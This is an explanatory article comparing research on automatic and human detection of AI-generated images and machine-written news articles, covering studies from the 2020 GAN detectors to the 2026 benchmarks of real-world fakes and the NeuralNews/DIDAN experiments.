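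The photographs used to train a generator also mattered. After training on faces from a StyleGAN built on celebrity photographs, Xception detected only 5.9% of faces from one built on pictures of ordinary people. ForensicTransfer, trained on uncompressed faces from the second StyleGAN, detected 99.2% of such faces, but only 0.1% after light compression, when the researchers saved them as JPEG files at quality 90. Xception still detected 99.5% at that quality, but only 28.4% at quality 10.

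Hulzebosch and colleagues also simulated training a detector on every available generator and then using it on a newer one. They trained the detectors on faces from ProGAN, StarGAN and GLOW and tested them on StyleGAN. Xception did best, with an average accuracy of 62.4%. It correctly identified nearly all the genuine photographs, but it detected 49.5% of the faces from one StyleGAN and 0.1% of those from the other. Neither detector was trained on the varied, deliberately damaged images that Wang and colleagues used, so these results show that recognising unfamiliar generators depends heavily on how a detector is trained.

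Sabel and Johansson, at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, similarly found that three detectors of generated faces did not generally work well on unfamiliar sources without further training. But a few examples could make a large difference. One detector averaged 96.8% accuracy after further training on three images from each new source of real or generated faces.

Gragnaniello and colleagues considered it "overly optimistic" to think GAN pictures were easy to detect. They trained seven detectors on Wang and colleagues' ProGAN images and tested them on about 39,000 generated pictures, nearly all from other GANs. Several detectors had an AUC above 0.9, but accuracy at a fixed cut-off was lower, and few did well when false positives had to be rare. They reported "catastrophic effects" from halving the pictures' width and height, as one would expect if the evidence lies in the finest detail.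 They concluded that researchers were "still very far from having reliable tools".

ResNet-50 shrinks an image in its first layer, which discards fine detail before the network has analysed it. When Gragnaniello and colleagues removed that step, accuracy rose by about 15 points on average, and from 59.2% to 93.5% on BigGAN. Training the modified network on pictures from 23 StyleGAN2 models instead of ProGAN raised accuracy on BigGAN to 96.5%, and accuracy was at least 90% on every GAN tested.

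This seems to contradict Frank and Holz, who found StyleGAN2 a poor source of training data. But they used only two kinds of object and the unmodified network, and they suggested that more variety might help. Given both results, StyleGAN2 pictures are probably not unsuitable for training in general.

In December 2021 Cozzolino and colleagues, from the same group in Naples, reported a detector that made the original claim about GANs look more plausible. They kept the full-size first layer and added a training stage in which the network saw several damaged copies of each image and learned to represent them alike. The damage included noise, colour changes and missing patches as well as blur and compression. Trained only on ProGAN images and the matching photographs, the detector averaged 95.6% accuracy at a fixed cut-off of 0.5. With a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 93.4% of generated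 pictures on average, but only 77.6% of smaller StyleGAN2 pictures. Compressing or resizing the test images barely changed its accuracy.

The result was similar for StyleGAN3, a newer member of the same GAN family. NVIDIA, which worked with researchers on detecting StyleGAN3 images, reports that one detector reached up to 95% accuracy on them without having trained on any. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how the detector did in less favourable conditions.

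### What "easy" meant

In 2020, "easy" meant that a program could tell generated pictures from genuine ones if it had the generator's unaltered files and the generator belonged to a familiar family. None of these tests included diffusion models. The strongest early results for GANs also assumed that someone could choose a suitable cut-off for each generator.

The claim did not concern how convincing the pictures looked to people. Hulzebosch and colleagues tested that by showing each of 496 volunteers nine real faces and nine StyleGAN faces, after removing generated faces with obvious faults. The volunteers recognised 65.3% of the generated faces and 74.8% of the real ones. They recognised 76.5% of generated faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels but only 54.0% at 256 by 256. More than half of those who described their background had studied AI or worked with it. The others recognised 57.1% of the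 generated faces.

Volunteers who received feedback after each answer recognised 70.9% of the generated faces, compared with 60.4% for those who did not. Cozzolino and colleagues cite two studies of more advanced GANs, including StyleGAN2, in which untrained viewers were right about half the time. In one, trained viewers with unlimited time were right only about 60% of the time.

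## Are the AI-generated news pictures of 2026 still easy to spot?

Detectors can't reliably spot AI-generated news pictures. The best detectors of 2026 still recognise more than 90% of pictures that come straight from a generator. But when researchers tested 24 detectors on generated and edited pictures that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, 18 missed more than half. General vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, did better on average than programs built for the task.

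### How the GAN result weakened

The first setback for detectors came with diffusion models. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested a detector that Sheng-Yu Wang's group had trained on ProGAN pictures. It caught 3% to 5% of the pictures from three newer generators, two diffusion models and the autoregressive DALL-E, while correctly classifying more than 99% of the photographs as real.

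They attribute this to training, which had only required the detector to find the GAN pattern. It never had to learn what photographs have in common, so "real" became a "sink class", a category for anything without that pattern. A diffusion model may leave its own pattern, but the detector labels its pictures real unless that pattern resembles a GAN's.

Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) found much the same in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, even with diffusion models that leave clear spectral peaks as GANs do. On resized and compressed pictures, the best of four detectors trained on ProGAN averaged 61.5% accuracy over 12 generators. The detector's AUC averaged 90.8%, so much of the loss came from an unsuitable cut-off, as with GANs. DALL-E 2's images were harder to detect. They had weak peaks, and the detector's AUC on them was 64.4%, too low for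 any cut-off to work well.

Ojha and colleagues proposed a remedy that many later detectors have adopted in some form. They used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures with captions, without changing it. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and their program gives a new picture the label of the training picture with the most similar list. Accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar diffusion and autoregressive generators rose by 25.9 percentage points. Their test has since become easy. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports 97.3% average accuracy on it for a detector that was also trained only on ProGAN pictures and matching photographs.

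### Shortcuts in the training pictures

Some detectors of that period worked partly because the real photographs were JPEGs and the generated pictures were saved in a lossless format. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues measured this effect on GenImage, a widely used collection of photographs and generated pictures. When they compressed the generated pictures, detectors classified many more of them as real.

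That result alone proved little, because compression can also destroy the traces that generation leaves. So the researchers took genuine photographs, which have no such traces, and compressed them from PNG, a lossless format. One detector classified 80.5% of the PNG photographs as real, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression, so compression by itself made a picture more likely to count as real.

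Detectors could also use image size as a shortcut, because each generator in GenImage produces pictures of a single size, while the photographs vary in size. A detector trained on BigGAN pictures, which measure 128 by 128 pixels, was accurate on most photographs but not on very small ones.

The researchers then trained a standard network on photographs and generated pictures with the same compression and similar sizes. Its average accuracy across GenImage's generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Accuracy fell slightly on generators whose pictures were the same size as the training pictures, which suggests that the shortcut had inflated those scores.

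The subject of a picture can mislead a detector too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, trained a detector on real cats and generated dogs, then tested it on real dogs and generated cats. Its performance dropped sharply because it had relied heavily on which animal was shown. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) presents B-Free, a detector trained on photographs and generated versions of the same scenes, so that it can't use the subject to tell them apart. Similarly, if the news photographs in a training set come from press agencies and the generated pictures from art websites, a detector can score well by learning the difference in style.

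### Pictures that drew notes on X

Those studies cover generators and test sets from 2022 to 2024. More recently, Chrysidis and colleagues tested six programs on about 21,700 images posted on X between 2023 and 2025. All the posts had Community Notes, in which users add context to posts they consider misleading. Half the images were AI-generated, and half were miscaptioned photographs from the same years. Because the two groups are the same size, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

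| Program | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI (image detector) | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE (image detector) | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| B-Free (image detector) | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general model) | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general model) | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5-mini (general model) | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

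Even the best of these models, GPT-5-mini, would be hard to use in a newsroom. Given 1,000 pictures, 100 of them generated, it would flag 55 of the generated ones and about 135 of the real ones.

Detection rates also fell for newer pictures, which the averages don't show. RINE caught 74.7% of the generated pictures from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. B-Free fell from 70.7% to 41.7%, and Gemma 3 from 82.2% to 62.2%. False positive rates stayed roughly stable, so the programs were missing the output of newer generators rather than flagging fewer pictures of every kind. The researchers used the image detectors as published, without further training, so the decline shows how detectors perform on newer pictures if they are not updated.

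The labels in this test contain errors. Chrysidis and colleagues assigned them by searching the notes for keywords and asking Gemma 3, which read the note as well as the post. When they checked samples by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels and 92% of the "miscaptioned" ones for images, so even a perfect detector could have lost several points. Gemma's score may be too high because it helped assign the labels. But errors of this size would not cut a detector's true positive rate nearly in half over three years unless the labels had become much worse in that time.

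The photographs in the genuine half of the test matter for the 2020 comparison because each came from a post labelled as misleading. A perfect image detector would still have classified them all as genuine.

### Fabrications collected from news and fact-checks

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a smaller collection with more carefully checked labels, containing 600 AI-generated or edited images and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Language models searched news sites, fact-checks and social media for candidates. Human reviewers then accepted a picture as AI-made only if they had evidence about that particular image, such as an admission by its creator or the original photograph. The team used no image detector to choose the pictures, since that could have favoured fakes that detectors already catch.

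The researchers tested ten image detectors, six vision-language models trained to find fakes ("forensic" models), and eight general vision-language models. The table gives each group's average and best member.

| Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% | 66.6% (B-Free) |
| Forensic vision-language models | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% | 67.7% (UniGenDet) |
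| General vision-language models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% | 79.2% (Gemini-3.8-Flash) |

Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 60.0% of the generated pictures and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the real photographs. In the newsroom with 1,000 pictures, it would flag 60 of the 100 generated ones and about 14 of the real ones. An editor would have good reason to investigate a flagged picture. An unflagged picture would still have about a 4% chance of being generated, compared with 10% before the check.

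At least three quarters of the 24 programs classified the same 222 fakes, or 37%, as real. Every program misclassified eight of them. The widely missed pictures included generated scenes and edits, such as an invented tower near the Taipei 101 skyscraper and a collage that placed a football official at two matches.

Good results on older benchmarks can be a poor guide to how a detector will do on newer images. PE-518, a detector that Yu and colleagues trained themselves, averaged a balanced accuracy of 95.0% on eight earlier benchmarks but 60.6% on the new collection. Its true positive rate, the share of generated images it caught, fell from about 93% to 23%. Some of its training pictures came from the same source as one of the eight benchmarks, but it also scored above 90% on the other seven.

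A better cut-off would have helped many of the GAN detectors of 2020, but not PE-518. Its AUC fell from 98.6% to 56.6%, so it ranked generated pictures above real ones only slightly more often than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a combination of realistic scenes, small edits and damage from online sharing. Many earlier collections took their fakes from accounts and communities that openly publish AI images, often to show off what a generator can do.

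B-Free wrongly flagged 3.1% of the photographs in this test but 27.8% of those in the X test. Yu and colleagues took their photographs mainly from news organisations such as ABC and CBS, while the photographs from X had already passed through a social network, and some may have been mislabelled. A newsroom that checks readers' pictures should probably expect more false alarms than one that checks agency photographs.

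The collection also leaves out fakes that nobody has exposed, and 131 of its 600 came from a single fact-checking site, Lead Stories, so it can't show how detectors would do on all generated pictures online. General models may be able to score higher than 79.2%, because they ran with their reasoning switched off or set low and received only the image and a standard instruction.

### Why general models do better

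Some of the general models' success comes from using the text around the picture. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the post as they found it and a crop that showed only the picture. Cropping lowered the average true positive rate of general models by 12.8 points. It raised that of image detectors by 5.0 points, perhaps because the picture then filled more of the input.

The loss depended on what the crop removed. On 12 posts, it removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a generator's logo, and text describing the supposed event, and the rate for general models fell by 44.8 points. On 35 posts where it removed neither, the rate rose by 1.1 points. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rejected a post about a train, citing the visible watermark of Sora, the company's video generator, but accepted the cropped picture as plausible news footage.

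This can't be the whole explanation, because the balanced accuracies in the table come from the cropped pictures. General models can also compare a scene with what they learned in training about places and events. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, flagged a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, with the explanation that the real sign had not burned in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the same picture because the firelight, smoke and terrain looked consistent. Gemini recognised a generated picture of a flooded Disney World partly because the layout did not match the real park.

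These cases are weaker evidence than the cropping experiment because a model's stated reason may not be how it reached its answer. Some models' training data may also have included the pictures or articles debunking them. Either way, the advantage should shrink when an event is new or a place is little known. If someone generates a picture of a small town's flooded main street to go with the invented dam failure, a model may have no landmark or record to compare it with.

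Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SYNCRED-BENCH*, tested pictures where such knowledge seems to help less. They used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 fake notices, receipts, chat windows, news pages and similar items, all containing false claims. At a false positive rate of no more than 5%, 15 general models caught 10.5% of the fakes on average, while three commercial detectors caught 57.6%. In one example, a model judged a false notice about a postponed exam to be real, citing its consistent typography and paper texture.

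Individual models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 69.5% of the fakes, while several models caught none. The best commercial detector, from the company Hive, caught 75.2%. A majority vote of human annotators identified 63% of the fakes but also flagged 27% of the real images. All the fakes came from one generator, so the ranking might change with another. Still, the results are a reason not to replace specialised detectors with general models for every kind of picture.

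Image detectors and general models make different mistakes. In the X test, all three image detectors missed a generated picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, and all three general models caught it, perhaps because the scene was so unlikely. The results were reversed for a picture that appeared to show former President Biden. On WildAIGC-Bench, Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that every image detector had missed, and the detector B-Free caught 79 that Gemini had missed.

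Combining two programs does not reliably improve detection. Yu and colleagues tried flagging a picture whenever either program flagged it. When they paired an image detector with a general model, the true positive rate typically rose by 9.4 points, but the false positive rate rose by 9.0. Only 35 of 80 pairs had higher balanced accuracy than the general model alone.

### Why small edits escape

Most of an edited photograph still comes from a camera, so any traces of a generator may lie only in the altered part. A detector that gives the whole picture a single score can miss them among the genuine pixels. Zhang and colleagues argue that even fully generated pictures from modern diffusion models contain only sparse, local traces, and that averaging over the whole picture dilutes them. Averaging dilutes the traces of a small edit even more.

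Some detectors never receive the altered part of a picture. Effort, one of the ten image detectors in the WildAIGC-Bench test, examines only a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the middle, so it can't detect an edit near the edge of a large photograph. PE-518 uses the whole picture but resizes it to 518 by 518 pixels, which removes fine detail from larger pictures.

Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the edits. They counted a program as right about a pair only if it flagged the edit and passed the original. Most programs passed both versions in 17 of the 20 pairs. Gemini got the most pairs right, with eight, and PE-518 got none.

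One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront, which was submitted as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 programs classified both the original and the edited version correctly. Another edit added a bus to a flyover in Mumbai, as if it had become stuck where the lanes narrow, and 20 programs classified the picture as real. When luxury-brand clothing was added to Australian ministers, 22 did. Like the tears added to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face, these edits change what a photograph seems to prove while leaving most of it intact.

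Lowering the cut-off score for flagging a picture would catch more edits but also flag more originals. B-Free gave the edit a higher score than its original in 13 of the 20 pairs, where guessing would give about 10, but it classified only four pairs correctly. The cut-off needed to separate an edit from its original can differ from one pair to the next.

Using AI to sharpen poor footage adds details that the camera did not record, which can give a blurry figure a clear but false face. In one such case, 23 of the 24 programs classified the result as real.

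### What retraining can fix

Detection looks much easier in other tests from 2026. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SSAFE*, used the Perception Encoder, a general-purpose vision network that had learned from pictures and text together, and trained only a simple linear classifier on its output, leaving the network unchanged. They tested this detector on recent smartphone and stock photographs and on pictures from 28 generators, including Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. It correctly classified 98.3% of the photographs and 94.4% of the generated pictures.

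The researchers trained the same kind of detector on four sets of images, so comparing the results shows the effect of the training pictures. All the results below come from that one test. In the last two rows, the second column counts a generator once for each kind of subject it appears with.

| Training set | Generators | Training images | Generated pictures caught | Photographs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
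| AIGIBench | 2 | 288,000 | 78.4% | 65.6% |
| OpenFake | 35 | 50,000 | 94.9% | 29.7% |
| Combined older sets with recent photographs added | 28 | 50,000 | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| A selection from the combined set, with a newer generator added | 8 | 10,000 | 94.4% | 98.3% |

A detector trained on OpenFake, which covers many recent generators, caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged about 70% of the genuine photographs. Lee and colleagues blame existing training sets, whose outdated photographs look different from those taken with a modern phone. Retraining therefore has to include current photographs as well as pictures from new generators.

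The small selection in the last row covered mostly older generators, such as BigGAN and early versions of Stable Diffusion. A detector trained on it still caught 98.7% of the Nano Banana pictures, compared with 41.7% after training on AIGIBench. A well-chosen training set can therefore prepare a detector for some generators that are not in its training data. However, the same detector missed more than a quarter of the pictures from two others, Ideogram and Halfmoon.

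Updating a detector for such cases may take very few examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet*, collected pictures from 64 generators, 20 of them commercial systems whose workings are secret. Detectors with nearly perfect scores on GenImage did no better than guessing on some recent systems, and accuracy fell as low as 0.12%. When the researchers showed their own detector ten pictures from Seedream 4.0, a commercial generator, its detection rate rose from 20.4% to 73.1%. With ten examples from each of the 64 generators, it caught an average of 88.2% of the generated images and passed 97.1% of the images that were not AI-generated.

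Such updates can make a detector forget what it learned before. Wang and colleagues reduced this forgetting by mixing old training pictures into each update. After five updates, accuracy on the original kinds of picture was still 99.8%.

Frequent retraining is therefore practical for a platform that can obtain sample pictures whenever a new generator appears. It would probably have slowed the decline that Chrysidis and colleagues measured. Detectors would still lag behind new generators, because a generator's first pictures can spread before anyone has collected examples.

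It is less clear how much retraining would help with the pictures in WildAIGC-Bench. Yu and colleagues tested neither of these two detectors, but they tested OmniAID, another detector published in 2026. Its balanced accuracy was 98.6% on an earlier collection of social media images and 62.5% on theirs. PE-518 comes from the same family of vision networks as Lee and colleagues' detector but differs in size and training. The *SSAFE* and *Fleet* studies also concentrated on wholly generated pictures, so their high scores are not evidence that retraining would help detectors catch a removed car or an added bus. People can also defeat detectors by deliberately processing a picture.

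## What happened when real photographs were paired with machine-written articles?

In tests by Tan and colleagues, untrained readers recognised only 42.7% of the machine-written articles that appeared with genuine photographs and captions. The researchers' detector, DIDAN, classified 85.6% of articles correctly, mostly by checking whether the caption and the article mention the same names. The study included no generated pictures, so neither result shows that genuine photographs make detection harder. A 2026 experiment using both kinds of picture supports the 2020 judgement that they do, at least for generators whose output was used to train the detectors.

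### The NeuralNews collection

Tan and colleagues took the real articles in their NeuralNews collection from GoodNews, a set of New York Times articles from 2010 to 2018. *Journalistic Guidelines Aware News Image Captioning* (2021) gives the size of GoodNews as 257,033 articles. The researchers generated articles by giving the original titles and texts to GROVER, a language model that writes news and can also detect its own writing. A separate program wrote new captions based on the articles.

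Both the articles and their captions can be real or generated, which makes four types, with about 32,000 articles of each. All four types keep the original photographs. About 61% of the articles have one picture, 21% have two and 18% have three.

In one example, GROVER's article reports that the St. Louis Cardinals beat the New York Mets on a Friday night, helped by Paul DeJong's seventh-inning home run. The original caption places DeJong's home run in the second inning of a Sunday win. Someone who compares the article with the caption may notice that they describe different games, but a photograph of DeJong after a home run fits either.

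The researchers expected forgers to prefer combining a generated article with a real caption. GROVER wrote fluently, but captioning programs of the time often repeated names without connecting words, and one caption in the collection is just the word "media". A bad caption on a real article also seemed less harmful to the researchers, because the caption is a small part of what people read.

### How readers did

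The readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. Untrained readers decided whether a person or a machine had written an article. Trained readers first studied examples of mismatches between articles, pictures and captions. A third group saw only the title and text, with hints to look for mismatches between them. The table shows how often each group was right.

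| Article and caption | Untrained readers | Trained readers | Text only, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real article, real caption | 64.0% | 70.7% | 49.2% (no caption) |
| Real article, generated caption | 34.0% | 78.7% | not tested |
| Generated article, real caption | 42.7% | 56.7% | 68.8% (no caption) |
| Generated article, generated caption | 44.0% | 55.3% | not tested |

Text-only readers caught more of the generated articles than trained readers who also had the pictures, but this may not mean that the photographs misled people, because the text-only readers were more suspicious of every article. They took 50.8% of the real ones for machine-written, compared with 29.3% among trained readers. Averaging the accuracy on real and generated articles gives 59.0% for the text-only group and 63.7% for trained readers with real captions. Untrained readers averaged about 53%.

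The groups also had different answer options. Untrained readers had two, text-only readers had three (two of which meant "machine"), and trained readers had seven (six of which meant "machine"). Because both the hints and the answer options differed, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the pictures. It does suggest that training helped, because accuracy rose on both real and generated articles. If readers had only become more suspicious, accuracy on the real articles would have fallen.

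Tan and colleagues don't report how many people took part. The percentages for readers who saw pictures are consistent with 150 answers per article type. If that is right, chance could move each figure by about 8 points in either direction, so the gap of less than 5 points between trained and text-only readers could easily be due to chance.

The highest score in the table, 78.7% for trained readers on real articles with generated captions, includes many readers who misidentified the problem. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it named any mismatch involving the pictures or captions. More than half of the trained readers (52.0%) answered that a picture didn't fit the article, although both were original. Only 22.0% answered that a caption didn't fit the article or that a picture didn't fit its caption.

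Mistaking an original photograph for a bad match is understandable, because news photographs often have only a loose connection to the story. An article about the British Prime Minister, for example, may show only a flag. In a separate test, readers rated how trustworthy the articles seemed and whether the text matched the pictures. They disagreed widely about the match. They rated human-written articles with real captions the most trustworthy, but only by a small margin.

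Later studies suggest that people find text from newer models harder to recognise as machine-written, with or without a photograph. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes an experiment by Clark and colleagues with text from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Untrained readers did no better than chance, and training raised accuracy only to 55%.

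In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on news texts written by people and by six language models. Participants could not reliably tell the two apart, even when the model was small by current standards. People who described themselves as knowledgeable did somewhat better.

### How DIDAN scores an article

DIDAN looks for signs that an article doesn't belong with its pictures and captions. Standard programs for matching pictures with sentences were little help, because they were trained on captions with general words such as "woman" or "dog", while news captions name particular people and places. When Tan and colleagues tried one on GoodNews, it ranked the correct caption first for only 0.1% of pictures. Adding face recognition and a program that finds names raised this to 1.0%.

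DIDAN therefore combines general matching with a direct check on names. It first converts the article, captions and pictures into numbers. A language model called BERT turns each word into a list of numbers, and DIDAN averages these lists within each sentence and then across sentences to get one list for the whole article. Another program finds regions of each picture that probably contain objects. The code that Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020) published with the paper uses 36 regions per picture.

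Next, DIDAN relates every word in the caption to every region in the picture. Training teaches it to convert words and regions into a common form, so that it can measure the similarity of region k and word l on a scale from −1 to 1:

s(k,l) = (v_k · w_l) / (‖v_k‖ ‖w_l‖)

Here v_k is the list of numbers for the region and w_l the list for the word. DIDAN then turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1 for each word:

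a(k,l) = exp(s(k,l)) / Σ exp(s(i,l))

The sum runs over all regions i. Suppose a picture had only three regions, and the word "ambulance" had a similarity of 0.9 with a vehicle, 0.1 with the pavement and −0.2 with the sky. The weights would be about 0.56, 0.25 and 0.19. DIDAN mixes the three regions in these proportions to describe the picture as it relates to "ambulance". It does the same for the other words in the caption and averages the results.

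With 36 regions, this formula can't concentrate the weight on a single object. Even if one region had a similarity of 1 and the other 35 had −1, that region would get only about 17% of the weight. Each word's description is therefore always largely a blend of the whole picture, which may be one reason the photographs added little.

The check on names is much simpler. A program marks named entities, such as people, places and organisations, in the article and the caption. An indicator is 1 if the two share at least one named entity, and 0 if they share none. In the baseball example, DeJong's name makes the indicator 1, even though the article and the caption disagree about the day and the inning.

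A small neural network takes the article's numbers, the description of the picture and the indicator. For each picture and its caption, it outputs a score between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the article is to be human-written. DIDAN combines these scores into one for the whole article:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

An article with three pictures that score 0.4 each gets 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, which is 0.784. Each score alone suggests that the article is more likely machine-written than not, but the combined score makes it look human-written. The formula would be right if the three scores were independent evidence that at least one picture belongs with the article, but all three depend on the same article text.

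The rule also lets one good match outweigh any number of bad ones, because an extra picture can never lower the score. If one picture scores 0.9 and another 0.05, the article gets 0.905. A forger could therefore add a genuine photograph whose caption shares a name with the article and leave the mismatched pictures in place. The rule makes no difference for the 61% of articles that have only one picture.

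The published examples list this score alongside a separate score for machine generation, and each label matches the higher of the two.

### Training on mismatched articles

In NeuralNews, a generated article keeps the photographs and real captions of the original it replaces. A detector trained only on real and generated articles can learn to recognise GROVER's style without using the pictures. Tan and colleagues therefore added real articles paired with pictures and captions from other real articles, and trained DIDAN to give these combinations low scores. Because people wrote all the text in these examples, DIDAN can't rely on style and has to learn whether the article, pictures and captions belong together. Such examples take almost no work to make from ordinary news archives.

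The table shows DIDAN's accuracy with and without this training, and with and without the indicator for shared names. The researchers used only real and generated articles with real captions, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the last column, DIDAN was trained on articles from a smaller version of GROVER and tested on articles from the larger one.

| Mismatched articles in training | Indicator for shared names | Same generator in training and test | Different version of GROVER in training |
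|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 56.4% | 53.7% |
| No | Yes | 68.8% | 66.3% |
| Yes | No | 70.3% | 57.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 85.6% | 77.6% |

A detector that used only the article's text scored 56.0%. When the generator was the same, the mismatched articles and the name indicator each raised DIDAN's accuracy by 12 to 14 points, and together they raised it by 29. With the other version of GROVER, the mismatched articles helped much less unless DIDAN also had the name indicator. The indicator seems to have carried over to that version better than whatever else DIDAN had learned.

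The researchers also trained DIDAN without any generated articles, using only real articles with matching and mismatched pictures. It scored 64.1% with the indicator and 54.5% without it. This result is the most relevant for someone who doesn't know which language model a forger uses. The 77.6% result is sometimes useful too, but it involved two versions of GROVER, which are much more alike than two models from different companies.

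### How much the photographs contributed

When Tan and colleagues removed the photographs but kept the captions, DIDAN's accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 81.9%. With the photographs but no captions, it fell to 56.9%, barely above the text-only detector's 56.0%. DIDAN was therefore mostly comparing the articles with the captions. *NewsCaption* (2024) likewise concludes that analysing the images has limited impact in this setting, and that articles and captions are better evidence.

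Several of the published examples fit this explanation. GROVER wrote an article about a man named Jon Vernick who jumped from an ambulance, but the original caption names Yaugeni Kralkin. DIDAN correctly classified the article as machine-written. It wrongly classified a real essay by the novelist Ann Patchett about her dream house the same way. The caption names Patchett, but the printed passage is in the first person and doesn't name her.

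DIDAN wrongly accepted GROVER's article on the merger of United and Continental Airlines as human-written. Both airlines appear in the article and the caption. The article's central claim was also true, since the airlines had announced a merger, according to the caption. It would therefore have been wrong to call the article false, even though it was machine-written.

Names don't explain every result. GROVER also wrote an article about a food prize for a professor named Jack Eskenazi, to go with a caption about Robert Fraley of Monsanto. DIDAN classified the article as human-written, even though the printed passage mentions neither Fraley nor Monsanto.

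Other collections of altered news have allowed similar shortcuts. *NewsCLIPpings* (2021) reports a test on TamperedNews, in which software had changed the text of articles. A program that read only the names in those articles did about as well as a system that used both text and pictures. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) warns that a model can do well on such collections by learning accidental links between words and labels, without combining text and image.

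### Was the comparison fair?

Tan and colleagues could have tested their claim by adding a fifth type of article, with GAN pictures in place of the photographs. They did not, so the closest comparison is with the picture detectors of the time, and the results are mixed. DIDAN's 77.6% accuracy on a different version of GROVER is within the range that Wang and colleagues' detector reached on unfamiliar GANs. Its 64.1% accuracy without generated examples is near the bottom of that range.

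GAN pictures look easier to detect if someone can choose a suitable cut-off, or if the comparison includes the better detector that Cozzolino and colleagues reported a year later. The comparison is only rough, because DIDAN's figures are for whole articles and the others are for single pictures.

The original photographs and captions also made DIDAN's task easier in one respect. Its best clue was a real caption whose names didn't match the generated text. A forger who generates a picture for the article would write a new caption too, and could make the names match. That would remove the clue, although the generated picture might itself give the article away.

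The text-only baseline was a weak detector, trained on general features from BERT rather than on GROVER's own representation of text. On a different collection, made by GROVER's developers, a larger BERT model identified 73.0% of articles correctly from the text alone. GROVER scored 81.6%, and 90.1% when it also had the authors, date, website and title. These figures are not directly comparable with DIDAN's, but they suggest that a better text detector would have narrowed the gap.

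A detector could have beaten the text-only detector by counting sentences. In NeuralNews, 81.5% of the generated articles have between 11 and 40 sentences, compared with 54.4% of the real ones. A program that labeled every article in that range machine-written and the rest human-written would be right on 81.5% of the generated articles and 45.6% of the real ones. If the test articles have the same spread of lengths, its balanced accuracy would be about 64%, compared with 56.0% for the text-only detector. DIDAN averages over sentences, so it doesn't receive the length directly.

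All the articles came from one newspaper, whose captions usually name the people or places in the picture. Photographs on social media often have no separate caption, so DIDAN's accuracy without captions, 56.9%, may be a better guide to how well it would work there.

The most serious weakness is that the check on names depends on GROVER's mistakes. GROVER worked from the title and the original article, and it often left out the people in the caption or replaced them with others. Anyone using a current language model can paste in the caption and ask for an article that mentions everyone the caption names. The indicator would then be 1 for both real and generated articles and couldn't separate them. Without the indicator, DIDAN scored 70.3% on the version of GROVER it had trained on and 57.4% on the other version, and even those scores depend on whatever other mismatches GROVER left.

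Shen and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Misalignment*, make a similar objection to later collections of manipulated news. Many of these mismatch pictures and text artificially, which leaves obvious anomalies. They argue that real deceivers usually keep the two consistent. Their own collection pairs every altered picture with text that supports the alteration.

The invented dam failure would probably get past DIDAN's check on names. The caption of the 2019 photograph and the false article would both name the town, so the indicator would be 1.

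Tan and colleagues asked for tests with other news sources and a larger variety of language models, and for work on generators that keep text and image consistent. Their results don't show how well DIDAN would perform on articles from a current model.

### A test with both kinds of item

Shen's group at Nanjing University of Science and Technology has since run a test closer to the missing comparison. For *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (Shen, Oin and colleagues, 2026), they built Weibo26, a collection of 15,154 Chinese news posts from 2024 to 2026. It contains human-made posts, genuine photographs with machine-written text, and generated pictures with human-written text. Each group includes both true and false posts.

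Two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-VL, wrote texts to go with real news photographs. Six image generators made pictures to go with real and false news texts. Each generated text or picture entered the collection only if three reviewers agreed that it had the intended relation to the facts. The researchers also kept all posts about the same event together, so that detectors weren't tested on events they had been trained on.

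They then trained some detectors to recognise machine-written text and others to recognise generated pictures. The best text detector was 82.1% accurate. It caught 70.4% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the human-written ones. The best image detector was 99.4% accurate, catching 99.2% of the generated pictures and wrongly flagging 0.6% of the genuine ones. Even the weakest of the seven image detectors, at 82.2%, was as accurate as the best text detector.

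A detector can almost always find a generated picture in a post, but it misses about three in ten posts where the photograph is real and only the text is machine-written. This supports the 2020 claim much more directly than anything in NeuralNews.

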